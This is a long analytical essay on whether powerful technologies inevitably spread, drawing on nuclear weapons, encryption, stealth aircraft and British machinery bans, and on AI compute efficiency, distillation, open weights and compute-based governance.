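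Maas thinks his list is probably too short. Some projects left no public records. Others are so absent today that nobody suspects they were ever a serious possibility. When we hear that a government dropped a project, we tend to assume it would never have worked. Failures of arms control are easier to remember because the weapons still exist.

Only some of the cases show deliberate restraint. Weavers who went without the flying shuttle hadn't thought of it. The story about electric cars leaves out that petrol cars could go much further, which is a good reason to choose one for touring. By Maas's own account, concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure was the reason in only a few cases. In others it was cost, political instability, or a quarrel between departments. He argues that these matter too, because they show that technical failure is not the only thing that stops a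 technology. That is right, but a government can't rely on quarrels between its rivals' departments to contain a technology.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm other people. This excludes flying shuttles and hovertrains. Its researchers investigated three cases on the list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and estimated the value that people gave up in each.

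- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Scientists and environmental groups have blocked the experiments that would have to come before it.
- Nuclear power would have saved the countries that restricted it $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved 100,000 to a million lives and trillions of dollars during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ethics boards seldom allow them.

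These estimates are rough. Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the case studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, estimates that restricting nuclear power costs some countries tens of billions of dollars a year, and says only that faster vaccine trials could have saved "many thousands" of lives.

Korzekwa also explains how restraint worked. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Apparently, a few respected people can hold back a small field or let it grow. Regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they lean towards refusing.

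Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether those who gave up a technology had much to gain from it themselves. Giving something up takes less resolve when most of the benefit would have gone to other people. Society might have gained trillions from faster vaccine trials, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which power companies can't sell.

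Both lists have a flaw that mirrors Suleyman's. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picks the promising ones, and Maas looked for examples of restraint. However long such a list is, it can't show how often restraint succeeds, just as a long list of successes can't show how often technologies spread. The lists can still refute the claim that technologies always spread, because that takes only one good case.

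### How many of the cases are good ones

A sceptic can accept that many technologies never spread and still say that nobody missed them, because some didn't work and others worked no better than what people already had. This is a strong objection. Suppose that, in the worked example, 50 of the 80 technologies that did not spread never worked and 20 had equally good substitutes. That leaves ten that people held back even though they worked and were worth having. If we count only those ten as failures to spread, the share that spread is 120 out of 130, or 92%, which is higher than the 88% from the biased history books.

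But the sceptic has to apply the same filter to both groups. Some of the 120 technologies that spread must also have had good substitutes, and they should come out too. The sceptic can also easily conclude that an abandoned project would never have worked, since nobody finished it. Fifty years later, a project that a government cancelled for political reasons looks much the same as one that was hopeless from the start.

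Nuclear power is the most disputed case. Barnett and colleagues set it aside because it had substitutes that worked about as well. AI Impacts' estimates are some evidence that the substitutes were worse, because coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do. But the governments that gave up reactors still had electricity, and their voters hardly noticed the downsides.

The high price of reactors was also partly a result of the restraint. According to Korzekwa, reactors at first got cheaper with experience, as most new technologies do, with each doubling of total capacity cutting the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition made plants more expensive. Companies then built fewer, experimented less with small designs, and stopped learning how to build them cheaply. Korzekwa says safety oversight has increased US construction costs tenfold.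 So the fact that reactors can't compete today doesn't show that there was never much to resist, since the restraint is part of the reason they can't. This is also the sort of case a researcher following Geddes's rule would look for, in which people wanted a technology and its price was falling, but it stalled.

Even so, nuclear power is a poor example of a technology that failed to spread. Power companies built reactors in many countries from the 1950s on, and Italy banned them while neighboring France relied on them. Italy's ban shows that a rich country can refuse a valuable technology for decades at a cost it can bear, but not that the whole world can.

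Human cloning is closer to a worldwide refusal, since nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning offers no quick advantage, which is a fair objection to using it to predict what will happen with AI. A cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, so a general who wants an edge over a rival will look elsewhere. But some people would want a clone for private reasons, and a clinic could charge them a great deal. Cloning is therefore evidence against the popular idea that if people can do something, somebody will, but not against the narrower claim that people can't resist quick and overwhelming advantages.

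It is also too early to say whether cloning will stay unused. The Japanese restriction on guns that Dafoe described lasted far longer and still ended, and DARPA's decision about thinking machines delayed a technology that now exists. It would be a mistake to count a refusal that is still in force as permanent, or to leave it out because it might end. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so they record how long they followed each one. One can do the same with technologies by recording that cloning had not been used after thirty years, which will stay true whatever happens next. For some purposes that is what matters, since a government may want only ten years to prepare.

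### Nuclear weapons, where we can count the failures

A better test would be a technology that works, has no good substitute and gives its owner a quick military advantage. Barnett and colleagues name one themselves, saying that we should look at nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power to find out whether humanity can control technology. They point out that many countries developed and stockpiled these weapons.

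Nuclear weapons also suit the purpose because researchers have counted the countries that did not get them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries known to have at least explored starting a weapons programme since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched one (16 according to another summary of the same report), and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

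About a third of the countries that considered the bomb got it, compared with 59% of those that launched a programme. A claim about inevitability has to explain the countries that considered the bomb and decided against it, so they belong in the count. A sceptic could reasonably prefer the second figure, because looking into something is not the same as wanting it. But if we only counted countries that tried hard and long enough, we would again be choosing cases by their outcome.

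The counts also depend on definitions. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, which builds on Bleek's work, doesn't class them as nuclear states because they never had operational control of those weapons. Including them would add three countries to the count of those that got the bomb and three to the count of those that gave it up.

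Nine states had nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces*. South Africa, the tenth on Bleek's count, dismantled its arsenal. Informed people once expected far more nuclear states. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (transcript in *The President's News Conference*). He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25.

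By 1970, six countries had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having them. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998.

Kennedy's forecast that nuclear weapons would spread included the condition "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he meant the forecast as a warning about what would happen if nobody acted. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed a partial ban in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The small number of nuclear states may be partly the result of people taking the forecast seriously, so it doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong.

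Kennedy's forecast was not unusual. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of forecasts by US intelligence agencies and independent experts, and found that on the whole they greatly overestimated how many states would get the bomb. The independent experts did worse than the agencies. Yusuf attributes part of the early error to how forecasters reasoned before China's first test in 1964, when they mostly asked which countries had the technology to build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones intended to. The claim of technological inevitability rests on much the same reasoning, that countries will build what they can, and here it contributed to the overestimates.

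The forecasters had listed every country that eventually built the bomb as a suspect, but they overestimated how many countries would build one. They also underestimated how quickly a determined rival could do it. In August 1949, the CIA circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one five days later.

The lists of potential nuclear states are also useful because forecasters drew them up before anybody knew the outcome, as a fair sample requires. A secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave Kennedy in early 1963 named eight countries that might have the bomb within ten years. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built it, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not.

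Pelopidas (2011) argues in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that experts tend to remember the countries that surprised them by getting the bomb and forget the ones that surprised them by giving it up. He says American experts and officials have long seen nuclear history as a steady rise in the number of nuclear states, and that the word "proliferation" encourages this view. The word comes from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by division, a process that involves no decisions. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its weapons, intelligence agencies stayed suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work. When no weapons turned up in Iraq in 2003, many experts first suggested that somebody had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion.

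The nuclear case fits Barnett and colleagues' claim about *preventing the development* of a technology well, since nine states have the bomb and the most determined states were hard to stop. But anyone who says that powerful technologies end up with nearly everybody has to explain why more than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons eighty years after Hiroshima.

A sceptic can offer reasons why the bomb didn't spread further. Bombs need rare materials and know-how that is hard to pass on, and it would be rash to assume the same of AI. Many countries also didn't badly want the bomb. According to Yusuf, the superpowers held others back with a mix of threats and promises of protection. For West Germany or Japan, an American promise was a fairly good substitute for a bomb of their own, so the objection about substitutes applies here too. If countries want advanced AI more than they wanted the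 bomb, because it makes them rich as well as strong, the nuclear record will make AI look easier to contain than it is.

### Features of past restraint that AI lacks

Maas lists conditions that seem to have helped people give up a technology on their own, and thinks that AI lacks them or has them only weakly. He doesn't claim that his cases show how to restrain AI. Some abandoned technologies would have taken a long time to develop, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. In other cases, a single institution controlled the whole line of work and could end it with one decision. Sometimes the public found the idea repellent. By contrast, there are many AI companies, and they sell what they have at every stage of development. AI also lacks many of the features that allowed states to agree to ban particular weapons.

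Korzekwa also gives reasons to doubt that similar restraint would work for AI. The taboo on geoengineering held because the field was young and small, whereas thousands of people have built careers in AI. Inspectors can soon tell that a company is building a nuclear power station, but they may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training a new AI model or updating a search engine. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces roughly half the waste, but if one powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint that worked as well as it has for nuclear power would still not be enough.

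Korzekwa is more hopeful about norms. A company that built a reactor without permission, or infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator, would lose its reputation and perhaps its business, and this deters companies more than any fine. AI developers could face the same pressure if people everywhere came to see breaking AI rules as equally villainous. Korzekwa also thinks limits on using AI might slow its development, as they did with reactors, but is very unsure by how much, because a developer might make a dangerous system without first selling many safer ones.

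All this is a reason to give the cases of restraint less weight in a forecast about AI, but the same caution applies to the cases of spread. Nobody tried to stop electric light from reaching the public or thought that one lamp could endanger the world. A sceptic who sets aside nuclear weapons because AI is different must also set aside lamps and printing presses.

### Drawing a fairer sample

To find out how often powerful technologies spread, a researcher would have to list the technologies before looking at the outcomes. Geddes advises deciding which cases a theory covers, then studying all of them or, if there are too many, a random selection. For technologies, the list could come from documents of the time, such as military research budgets, government forecasts or patents from a given year. McNamara's list of eight countries is a small example. The researcher should judge how powerful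 each technology is by what people expected of it at the time, because the ones that spread will seem more important afterwards.

The next step is to decide what counts as spreading, including to whom and by what date. Italy had nuclear power stations in 1980 but had closed them all by the end of 1990, so whether nuclear power spread to Italy depends on the date chosen. Nuclear weapons had spread to nine states by 2026, which is a lot if the worry is nuclear war, but very little if the claim is that everybody ends up with the technology.

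For each technology that did not spread, the researcher then records the reason and how certain it is. The entries for the main disputed cases might look like this.

| Technology | What happened | Main reason | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| French hovertrains | The state dropped them | Conflicts of interest | Whether they would have beaten ordinary fast trains |
| Nuclear power | Widespread, but some countries restricted or banned it | Public opposition and regulation | How much cheaper it would have become |
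| Human cloning | No proven case after about a generation | Bans and moral objections | Whether anyone had a strong enough reason to do it |
| Geoengineering | No deployment and very few experiments | Opposition from scientists and activists | Whether opposition will last as warming gets worse |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them; most others that considered them stopped | Treaties, threats and promises of protection, and a lack of desire | How much each of these contributed |

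The researcher should also ask whether anybody seriously tried to stop each technology that did spread. For most of the famous ones, nobody did. Barnett and colleagues give some exceptions, such as the attempts by Catholic monarchs to control printing, and these belong in the sample along with nuclear weapons.

The dispute over containment is about how often a technology spread when it worked, people badly wanted it, and those able to make it tried together to hold it back. These conditions exclude light, steam, pottery, hovertrains and flying shuttles. Only a few cases would be left, of which nuclear weapons are the best documented. With so few, a careful researcher would give a wide range instead of a percentage, and it would be wrong to write "always" or "never".

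## Separating spread of knowledge from spread of working capability

Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth report, an official account of how its scientists had made the atomic bomb. It covered the physics of the chain reaction and how American factories had produced uranium and plutonium, but included little about the design of the weapon. Shops were selling it as a book within weeks. Knowledge of how the bomb works reached the public almost at once, while only a few governments have acquired working bombs in the eighty years since. Someone who says that the bomb "spread" could mean the knowledge or the weapons.

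Other people can acquire a technology in at least five ways, and what spreads is different in each.

| What others have | The atomic bomb | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| The published idea | Anyone with a library card, since 1945 | Anyone, since Google researchers described the transformer design in 2017 |
| The know-how to make it work | Designers in the few states that have run weapons programmes | Engineers who have taken part in large training runs |
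| A finished copy to use | No state has openly received one from another | Anyone who can pay for access or download an open-weight model |
| The ability to build their own | Nine states, and South Africa before it gave up its arsenal | Many companies and some universities, at very different levels |
| The ability to build the best | Five states have certainly tested two-stage hydrogen bombs | A handful of companies |

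People can skip stages. Norway flies the F-35, an American stealth fighter, but has never built a stealth fighter of its own.

People can easily prove a claim about one stage of spread and then apply it to another. "Nobody can uninvent the bomb" is true of the published physics, but people often conclude from it that any determined state will be able to build one, which needs separate evidence. People often make the same error about AI when they argue that no country can keep a lead in the best models because anyone can download a good one. The error can also lead people to underestimate spread. A minister who hears that only a handful of companies can build the best models may conclude that few people have access to dangerous capabilities, although models as good as the best of two years ago may be on thousands of private computers.

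### Nuclear weapons design

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, questions the claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and found that much of the work relied on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. The designers used computer programs that simplified the physics, so they needed judgement about when to trust the results. They developed this judgement by working with older designers and comparing predictions with test explosions.

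MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb. The United States took about three years, from 1942 to the first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union began its crash programme in August 1945, with a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and took four years. Britain took almost six years, from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, although several of its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries took longer than the United States, although copying should have been faster if documents were enough.

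These dates are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they look, because much of the time went into building reactors and making plutonium. The Soviet Union was also recovering from a devastating war, and Britain had far less money than the United States. The dates do show that a country can have the idea, the drawings and some of the people, and still need years to build a working bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers retired, the weapons would be partly uninvented, and anyone who wanted them would have to reinvent them. They accepted that reinvention would be easier than invention, because everyone would know the bomb works and ordinary firms now sell computers and components that the Manhattan Project had to make itself.

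Tacit knowledge also matters less for crude weapons. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers were so sure it would work that they never tested it before use. South Africa's bombs worked the same way. If a state could get the uranium, lost skills would therefore be a bigger obstacle to building the most advanced bombs than to building a crude one.

### Stealth aircraft

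In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves, which became part of the theory behind stealth aircraft, but the Soviet Union did not build one. The US Air Force had his work translated, and in the 1970s Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, realised that it could help predict how an aircraft would look on radar. Lockheed used such calculations to design the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft. The method was available in Moscow first, but the Americans had the computers, the engineers and the wish to use it.

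Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares two attempts to copy a leading weapon. HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship about three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. Chinese hackers had stolen American aircraft data, and China had far more money and access to foreign technology than earlier imitators. Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22, partly because China could not yet make a good enough engine.

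One explanation for why knowledge spreads more easily than working capability is complexity. A modern fighter aircraft has a huge number of parts that must work together within very fine tolerances, and each person in the large organisations that build it knows only a little of how to achieve this. Hackers can copy files, but they can't copy the experience engineers gain over twenty years of learning why turbine blades crack.

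China has since built hundreds of J-20s and put Chinese engines in the later ones, so the obstacle only delayed it. A sceptic can say that China acquired the capability anyway, but an American planner would reply that the secrecy served its purpose by giving the United States more than a decade without an equal.

### Encryption

In the 1990s, publishing an encryption program was enough to give other people the capability. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. At the time, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had broken the law, then dropped the case in early 1996. By then, MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could scan. Protesters also printed a short encryption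 program on T-shirts.

Anyone who typed in or scanned the source code of PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, had the same tool he did. They needed an ordinary computer, no rare materials, and only enough skill to run a program. Source code like this is both the instructions and very nearly the product, whereas someone with a description of a jet engine would still have to do most of the work of building one.

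Even so, the controls had some effect. American companies sold foreigners versions of their web browsers with deliberately short encryption keys. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez took about eight days to break a message encrypted by one of these browsers. People who knew and cared could get strong encryption, but most foreign customers used what came with the browser until the government relaxed the rules around 2000.

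Most people also found the strong version hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve volunteers 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, and most failed. Encryption became common only when companies built it into products that need no instructions. An expert could get privacy from the American government in 1991, often many years before an ordinary person could send a private message.

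### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Britain tried to stop both machines and the people who understood them from leaving the country. From 1718 it punished anyone who recruited its skilled workers for foreign employers, and from the 1770s it banned the export of textile machinery. It lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the last restrictions on machinery in 1843.

Samuel Slater learned to manage a cotton mill in Derbyshire, then sailed for America in 1789 without any drawings. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown already owned spinning machines based on Richard Arkwright's design, but nobody there could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory and was spinning yarn with them within about a year. So Brown had the idea and something close to a finished copy before Slater brought the know-how.

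The laws failed to stop the United States and Belgium from acquiring British methods. But Americans took about twenty years to match the machine Arkwright patented in 1769. The law can't be credited with all of that delay, because Britain and America were at war for eight of those years and few Americans had experience of large workshops. The case is weak evidence that bans on machines achieve much, but fairly good evidence that tracking skilled people matters more.

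After the ban ended, buying the machines did not make foreign mills as productive as British ones. Gregory Clark's *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987) compared cotton mills around the world in 1910, many of which used similar English equipment. One worker in New England did as much as nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China. Clark thought local culture explained this gap better than differences in technology or training.

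### Why old levels of AI get cheaper while the leaders move ahead

People can copy AI software, like encryption software, for almost nothing, but building the best AI systems, like building the best fighter aircraft, requires large, experienced organisations and expensive equipment. The cost of that equipment depends on how capable a system one wants to build and when.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this cost changes. A developer's money first buys a quantity of calculations, or "compute", which depends on the price and speed of chips. Those calculations then produce a level of performance, which depends on the quality of the training methods. If a developer invests *i* dollars, performance is

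*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)),

where *f*<sub>h</sub> turns dollars into calculations and *f*<sub>a</sub> turns calculations into performance. Both improve over time, with two consequences. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance than before, which they call the performance effect. In a graph in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, both come from one shift of the same curve, so any improvement that helps the followers catch up with yesterday's leader also helps the leader.

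The access effect can be large. Training a system to identify the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues.

For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better methods alone reduce the calculations needed. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, *C*, and assumed that

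*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the number of calculations used in training, *k* is how much ability rises with more of them, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The calculations needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

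Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a model with some new ability, and costs then fall sixfold each year. The last column shows what the company gets if it keeps spending $100 million on each new model.

| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | What $100 million buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $17 million | $600 million |
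| 2 | $2.8 million | $3.6 billion |
| 3 | $460,000 | $21.6 billion |

A smaller company with $2.8 million to spend can match the original model after two years. By then the leader has a model that would have cost $3.6 billion at the start, which the smaller company will need another two years to match. If both budgets stay the same, the smaller company stays two years behind. Because the cost of matching a given model falls sixfold each year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches each level about 2.6 years later (log 100 / log 6).

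Leaders keep their advantage only if better performance remains useful. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving almost no room for improvement. Once the leaders approach such a ceiling, everyone else catches up. Some harmful uses may also have a ceiling. If a model's instructions are already good enough for an attack to succeed, an attacker gains little from a better model.

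### What the sixfold estimate leaves out

The factor of six is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, because their three families of Meta models gave different values of *k*. Two families imply a fourfold or fivefold fall each year. The third implies a twentyfold fall, an estimate that Ho and colleagues trust less. At fourfold, matching the $100 million model costs about $6 million after two years. At twentyfold, it costs $250,000, which many university departments could afford.

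The estimate also counts only better methods and leaves out cheaper computing. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys from AI chips had doubled about every two years, which would halve the two-year figure to $1.4 million. Other costs missing from the estimate make catching up harder. The $100 million pays for one successful training run, but a developer also has to pay staff, collect data and run experiments that fail.

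Ho and colleagues leave out models made by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, includes them. For each of a series of scores on a general index of ability, the post finds the fewest calculations any model had needed to reach that score and measures how fast that number fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was almost sixtyfold.

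A commenter objected that the method seems unreliable because its results ranged from about twofold to about thirty-thousandfold a year, depending on the score. Newer models are also more likely to be tuned to the tests, and some do more of their reasoning when they answer, which moves part of the cost from training to use. The author's guess for the next year was twentyfold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. The commenter still agreed that catching up is much faster than the threefold rate earlier work had suggested.

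The calculation also assumes that followers know the leader's methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery. A follower without these methods may have to wait longer or spend more.

Some methods also work less well for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If much of the sixfold gain comes from such techniques, a small developer gets less of it than a large one.

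Finally, leaders don't keep their spending constant. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That total also covers research and serving customers, so most of the growth may not have gone into bigger training runs. But if a leader's training budget did grow fourfold a year, a follower on a constant budget would fall about nine months further behind every year, even with costs falling sixfold a year. The follower would still eventually reach any given level.

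### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether that gap is reassuring depends on what a policy is trying to prevent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns the best systems at any given time. A government might use one to learn how close companies are to human-level AI, or to limit how many rivals can build a leading model. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

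The cost of building the best model has been rising, so regulators who target only the most advanced models need to watch just a few very large projects. But the cost of reaching any fixed capability falls every year, so regulators who try to confine that capability to its first holders have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real uranium has stayed hard to enrich, so preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has been easier than preventing AI misuse would be.

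Whether export controls on chips are sensible therefore depends on what they are meant to prevent. Toner thinks they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight graphics chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed to train a leading model. The difficulty of stopping the basement setup is not an argument against using controls to limit large-scale training.

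The distinction doesn't apply to every dangerous ability, because some may never have required much computation. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. They note that similar tools could play a large part in designing biological weapons. Controls on very large training runs would not cover such tools from the start.

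### Open weights and distillation

So far the followers have had to train models themselves, but they can skip that if somebody gives them a finished one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers that training produced, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and, for much less than it cost to make, train it further. The developer can't recall the published copies. A thief who copies the parameters of a secret model can do much the same things with it.

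A language model's parameters reveal little about how to make a better model. A competent programmer could read every step of the encryption in Zimmermann's PGP source code and improve it. A model's parameters are a long list of numbers from which nobody can work out the training method, though some developers also publish a description of their methods. A firm that relies on other people's open models can have a very good one today and still be unable to build its successor.

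Distillation also passes on ability without the method. In March 2023, a Stanford team trained a small Meta model on 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. In a small blind comparison, people liked the resulting model, Alpaca, about as much as OpenAI's. But Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that such imitations picked up the stronger model's style much better than its accuracy. Human judges were impressed by the imitations' confident, well-organised answers, even though these were often wrong.

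Later results were better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a smaller open model on answers from its own reasoning model, R1, and the small model solved 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. The same small model solved only 47% when DeepSeek instead gave it the trial-and-error training that had produced R1.

A distilled model still depends on the model it learned from. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that cheap models are less alarming if each needs an expensive one to copy, because somebody must first pay to reach each new level of capability. That is somewhat reassuring about the frontier, but it limits the spread of an existing capability only if the model's owner can keep others from collecting enough answers to train a copy. OpenAI began hiding its models' raw reasoning from users in 2024, partly for competitive reasons. A company that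 sells access to millions of customers can slow copying, but it must still give them answers that can be used to train other models.

When others download or distill a model, its abilities spread, which matters if the worry is misuse. Such copying is poor evidence that the recipients could have built the model themselves, which matters more if the question is whether a rival would keep up after the leaders stopped publishing or selling. How far open models trail the best closed ones is an empirical question.

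### Leads that rest on computing power

Many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on computing power, because inspectors can find large data centres and a few companies make the best chips. These plans looked weaker after December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI models' abilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. GPT-4 had passed 10<sup>25</sup> by 2023, so these Claude models used at most about ten times as many calculations as GPT-4.

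If better methods produced most of the gains, a rival with the same methods could get close with far fewer chips than people had assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that work by monitoring computing power. One such proposal would let developers publish their algorithms freely, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, that assumption fails. Another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than the proposal assumed, so any pause would have to be shorter.

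Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that the first version of Anthropic's Claude Fable took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, matching it would still take around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a project large enough that inspectors might notice it. These are one outsider's estimates, but they show that the dispute is about how much computing the dangerous abilities need. That amount can fall a long way before monitoring becomes useless.

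Anthropic has changed its advice on the legal threshold for training computation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would miss some capable models and that the company had recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year, a tenfold lower threshold makes up for about fifteen months of progress. Any fixed threshold will correspond to greater ability over time, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering it or measure abilities directly. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of training runs.

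Computing power still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers have to run many experiments to find out which ideas work. A company with more chips can try more ideas, and so may find better methods first. Limiting a rival's chips would then slow its discoveries as well as its training runs. It would do less to slow a rival that learned the results from someone else and didn't have to repeat the failed experiments.

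A lead of this kind relies on secrecy. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reviewing how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the deleted information "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks that rivals lack some of what it knows and could use it.

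How long such secrets last depends on the kind of knowledge involved. If the important methods are single ideas that a researcher could explain in one conversation, they will spread as fast as people change jobs, and a follower with enough chips could use them within months. If they consist of thousands of small judgements, learned through experience, about data and why training runs fail, a rival would need to hire a whole team and give it time. AI development surely involves both, and the companies that know the proportions have good commercial reasons not to publish them.

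## Naming who receives the technology

Anthropic's training secrets would help a few rivals with enough chips and hardly anyone else, while instructions that let a novice make a pathogen would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. If both leaked, "AI secrets spread" would be true of each, but a minister who heard only that wouldn't know whether to worry about a foreign laboratory or a novice working alone.

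People who say that a technology spread usually have one of three kinds of recipient in mind.

| Recipient | Evidence that the technology has reached them | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| A few rival states | Tests, deployed weapons, and forces that have trained with them | Treaties, threats, promises of protection, sabotage |
| Many firms | Competing products, falling prices | Licences, export controls, liability for harm |
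| Any individual | Amateurs who succeed with it without expert help | Limits on what companies sell or publish, identity checks, better defences |

Nuclear weapons have reached only states, while Suleyman's lamps and phones have reached nearly everyone.

### What a state needs to adopt a weapon

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how many countries a military innovation reaches depends mostly on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. A change is hard if it disrupts what a force sees as its main job or threatens the standing of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

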